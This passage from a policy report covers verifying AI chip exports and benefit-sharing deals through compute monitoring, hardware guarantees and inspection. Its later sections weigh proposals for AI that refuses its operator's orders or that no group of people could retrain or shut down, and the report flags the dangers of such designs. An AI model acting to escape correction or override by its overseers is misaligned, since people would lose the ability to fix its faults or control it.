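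For now, the United States relies more on export licences, contracts and inspections, as in its agreement with Qatar. The rules have gaps. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that Chinese customers could generally still rent chips in data centres outside China, with some restrictions.

Nvidia has opposed building kill switches into chips. After China's internet regulator questioned it about possible "backdoors" in 2025, the company said that its chips had none and that hackers could exploit any that were built in. Hackers could also exploit foreign kill switches on American data centres.

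Remote limits would also make chips held in escrow useless to a host that seized them, because the American owner could disable them. The prospect of losing the chips would still be enough to deter the owner from breaking its promise, but if it did break it, the host's citizens would have no compensation for the benefits they had been promised.

Egan recommends that the United States keep control of the most capable computing infrastructure and supply its partners with computing power below the frontier. Egan observes that the chip caps of January 2025, since withdrawn, showed that the United States is "willing and able to control AI compute access". Under this strategy, partners would still depend on the United States for the best AI.

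A country buying chips can accept location checks without giving up much, and may get more chips in return because the exporter has less reason to fear smuggling. It should be much more reluctant to accept a remote limit. If it has to accept one, it could ask for a design that requires both its own approval and the exporter's before anyone can turn the chips off.

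## Verification and AI systems designed to keep commitments

Escrow and kill switches deter a country from breaking a promise only if other countries can tell when it has done so. Researchers have made much more progress on detecting breaches than on making them impossible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that methods for tracking exported chips could later help to monitor international AI agreements. But governments would still have to investigate and punish any violations these methods detected.

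### What a recipient would need to see

How hard a promise is to check depends on exactly what the promiser owes.

| What the promiser owes | What the recipient has to check | Can it check alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A share of profits | The company's accounts | No, but ordinary auditors can |
| Access to a named model | That the answers come from that model | Partly, by testing it |
| Access to the best model | That the promiser has no better one | No |
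| A number of hours on AI chips | The work the chips complete | Yes |
| A share of all the promiser's compute | The total, including any undeclared data centres | No |

Profits are fairly easy to check, because companies listed on American stock exchanges already publish audited accounts. But these accounts leave out much of the value of AI that a company uses itself rather than sells. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could gain a great deal while reporting little profit.

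Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish giving access to a particular model from giving access to the developer's best one. To check that it is getting a particular model, a recipient needs evidence that the supplier has not secretly substituted a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to prove in milliseconds which model produced an answer, where earlier methods took minutes. To check that it is getting the best model, the recipient would also need to know about every other model the developer has, including those it uses only internally.

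No technical check can show that access will last. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats whether it will last as a question about the supplier's political commitments.

### Why absence is harder to prove than delivery

Canada would notice at once if its payments or access stopped. But the United States could prove that it had no better model only by accounting for everything its computers had been doing. Harack and colleagues describe this as a general asymmetry. A state can prove it has a capability by using it, as countries have done with nuclear tests, but it needs a great deal of evidence to prove it lacks one.

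Baker and colleagues break the harder task into four claims that an inspector would have to confirm:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the process the promiser described.
- Those models have the properties the agreement requires.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

A promiser that wanted to cheat would do so wherever the checks were weakest.

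A country has a limited number of chips, so the more of their working time it can account for to inspectors, the less it could have used for a secret project. But if the country has many chips, even a small gap could leave room for a large project. If it declares a million chips and accounts for 98% of their time, the remaining 2% is equivalent to 20,000 chips working full time. Baker and colleagues count a project as large-scale if it uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

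Random sampling makes it easier to check declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors could later ask to have any piece of it tested against its fingerprint. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed would be the same however much data the centre handled.

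Sampling cannot find undeclared data centres. To find them, governments would need chip sales records, signs of large investments in electricity, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Taiwan and South Korea have an advantage because their companies know how many chips and how much memory they have shipped, but this advantage will fade as the United States makes more of its own.

Most verification research concerns this harder task because it deals with agreements to limit AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, does not cover benefit sharing. A recipient can avoid much of the difficulty by following Schelling's advice and asking for something it can observe, rather than "the best model" or a percentage of a total it cannot see.

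### How hardware-enabled guarantees would work

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building an inspector into the hardware. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip.
2. For each job, the second processor produces a signed receipt that records which data the chip used and how much computation it did.
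3. The processors on different chips combine their receipts into one claim. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a model, the claim might be only that training took fewer than 10 units, so the developer's other secrets stay private.
4. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign receipts.
5. The chip's owner, or a group of governments, can also set rules, and the second processor then blocks any job that breaks them.

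Anyone could inspect the design, which matters because a weaker country has reason to distrust equipment from a stronger one. Harack and colleagues write that when the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistan worried that the technology might let the United States stop it from using them.

The most valuable use for a recipient would be access that the supplier could not withdraw, which Petrie and colleagues call "irrevocable". A developer could send an encrypted model to a data centre in Canada, where only approved chips could unlock it. Canadians could then use the model privately but not copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. This might suit a developer willing to share a model but who thought publishing its weights was too dangerous.

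Whether the access was irrevocable would depend on who controlled the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices might have to install new software every three months or stop working. If only the United States could issue that software, it could remotely limit Canada's chips. Canada could ask for a permanent minimum set of permissions, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, so that its chips could always run that model. But then nobody could reliably correct a mistake in those permissions or withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

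A promiser could also bind its own chips for a fixed period. Suppose the United States reserved some chips for foreign users under a three-year rule that it could not cancel, and extended the rule every year. If it ever chose not to extend it, recipients would have two years' notice.

These devices could not bind a leading state forever, because a country that makes its own chips could gradually switch to chips without them. Petrie and colleagues argue that an agreement could still be stable if cheating brings at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. In a simplified calculation where keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, so a state would gain almost nothing by cheating. But a state with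 a decisive lead might see a 95% chance of winning and only a 2% risk of catastrophe. Cheating would then be worth 1.40, and the agreement would probably fail.

### What is feasible, and how soon

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 what governments could verify straight away and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable straight away? | After five years of serious effort? |
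|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The two kinds of agreement closest to benefit sharing are therefore the easiest to verify. Proving that a developer has no better model belongs in the third row, because it requires checking what data centres compute. On this estimate, a programme that began in 2027 would finish in 2032, which could be too late.

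Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to design and to reach a large share of the world's compute.

Harack and colleagues would combine the monitoring with a neutral data centre that both sides built and inspected together. The promiser would run its secret models there, and the other side would see only the result of an agreed test. Canada could use the centre to compare the model it receives with the best one the developer admits to having. The developer would want its private model to score badly, so the comparison would be only as reliable as the test.

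Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent kinds of check. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that tap network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and intelligence work, could start soonest because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues think that without substantial further research, a determined state could probably defeat the technical checks.

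In a small demonstration in November 2026, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current going into one Nvidia chip and fitted a statistical model to recordings of its declared work. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But it could fail without warning if the operator had corrupted the original recordings, so inspectors would have to supervise those closely. The test also covered only one chip, whereas a large data centre may have 100,000 or more, running far bigger models.

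Other parts exist only as designs. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it could start.

### Building the promise into the AI

If the United States stopped sharing, perfect verification would only let Canada detect this. Patell and Guest propose foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the option of breaking a promise. They describe two kinds for a promise not to attack. A state could build AI that lacked the abilities needed to overpower others, such as designing decisive new weapons, or AI that had those abilities but refused to use them that way, even on its operator's orders.

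Removing an AI's abilities does little to make a promise to share credible, because recipients want capable AI. Designing the AI to refuse to break the promise seems more likely to work, but this is harder for a promise to share than for a promise not to attack, which an AI can keep by doing nothing. To keep a promise to share, the AI might have to go on serving foreigners after its operator told it to stop, or refuse to work for the operator until it restored their access. Either would give the AI much more control over its operator.

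The mildest version would use a model specification, a document in which a developer states how it intends its AI to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing in respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. A clause on sharing could forbid the model to help anyone cut off a country covered by an agreement. The developer could still delete the clause, but a government could make it harder to do so quietly by requiring a public procedure for changes and an audit whenever anyone removed a guarantee.

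Patell and Guest compare this idea to treaty-following AI, which is designed to comply with treaties. For sharing AI's gains, the weak point would be the treaties themselves. An AI could follow the Outer Space Treaty faithfully without giving any country anything, because the treaty does not set an amount to share. It would also have to accept a lawful withdrawal, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows on three months' notice. A useful sharing treaty would need a definite formula, a court or panel to settle disputes about its meaning, and a much longer notice period.

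Davidson wants middle powers to demand that any superintelligence the United States builds refuse to crush them, whatever its owners want. Under this arrangement, their citizens might become very rich in absolute terms, but their countries would still fall far behind the United States. In a stronger version, developers would train the superintelligence to preserve other countries' equal access to frontier AI, which could prevent that relative decline.

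### Why such guarantees are hard to make

Developers cannot yet make a model follow its specification in every case. Patell and Guest note that users have often made models behave in ways their developers meant to prevent. A foreclosure guarantee would have to withstand the developer and its government, which have far more resources than ordinary users.

Anyone who holds the weights of a reliable model can retrain it, so recipients would also need proof that the model in use was still the one they had inspected. Hardware receipts might record changes to the model. They might also help show that a developer had trained a model to follow a particular specification, but Petrie and colleagues say that doing this in practice is still an open problem.

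The commitment would also have to survive in later models. AI already helps to develop its own successors, so each model would have to refuse to help build a replacement that lacked the same commitment. If the commitment had a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Ten generations might pass quickly if AI sped up research.

Another gap is that an AI's commitments may not cover its inventions. Patell and Guest warn that an AI might refuse to attack anyone and still help to develop technology that its owners could use in an attack. Similarly, an AI might give every country equal access to itself while its owners kept the medicines, robots and chip designs it had invented for them.

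The hardest thing to prove would be that no group of people could override the AI. For the guarantee to be truly binding, Davidson says, the United States would have to be unable to escape it by retraining the AI, turning it off, building a more powerful one, changing the law or sending in the army. Inspecting the AI's training could not prove this. Davidson compares the task to judging "who would win this civil war". The answer would depend partly on which side soldiers, engineers and other AI systems took, which no inspector could measure in advance.

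### Lasting power and bad terms

An AI that no group of Americans could override would have permanent political and military power over them. Davidson accepts that this might be deeply unpopular and seem insane to the United States. If the AI misunderstood the agreement or had some other fault, nobody could correct it. Patell and Guest add that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents. A technique for making AI respect sovereignty permanently could also lock in malicious or badly chosen principles.

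Bad terms are a particular danger in a sharing agreement because governments would be dividing an economy they cannot foresee. If nine governments agreed in 2028 to split a tenth of all AI profits among themselves permanently, a country outside the group, such as Kenya, would have no claim, however much the world changed. Intelsat's members replaced their first agreement after nine years, but an AI that enforced the original terms would have kept the American majority in place. Flexibility can also hurt recipients, as it did in 1994 when governments rewrote the seabed treaty to remove a duty to share technology.

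Patell and Guest reply that assurance may not have to be complete or permanent. One of their examples is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons might not rule out a first strike, but they could make one likely to fail, so a rival would have less to fear. Partial assurance could also help recipients of AI. Suppose Canada saw a 40% chance of losing access to American models within ten years, and modest safeguards would reduce that to 20%. It would still need a backup, but it could reasonably use the models for more of its public services. Two years' notice of a cut-off would give it time to move its hospitals to another system, and fixed-term agreements would let both sides correct mistakes.

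Temporary guarantees are less useful to a country that does not expect to catch up. When Canada's guarantee expired, a stronger United States would decide whether to renew it, and Canada would have less to offer in return. Canada would benefit from using the protected years to acquire things it could keep, such as chips and models located within its borders.

Davidson expects a handover of control to AI to be gradual, with no clear point after which people could no longer take it back. It would therefore be hard for other countries to tell when the guarantee had become real, and for Americans to tell when they were about to lose control. Davidson suggests that, in the meantime, middle powers press for access to the specifications of powerful models that the American government uses, and argue for military AI that obeys international law. Access to a specification would let Japan or Britain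 notice if a clause protecting them disappeared, though it would not bind the United States.
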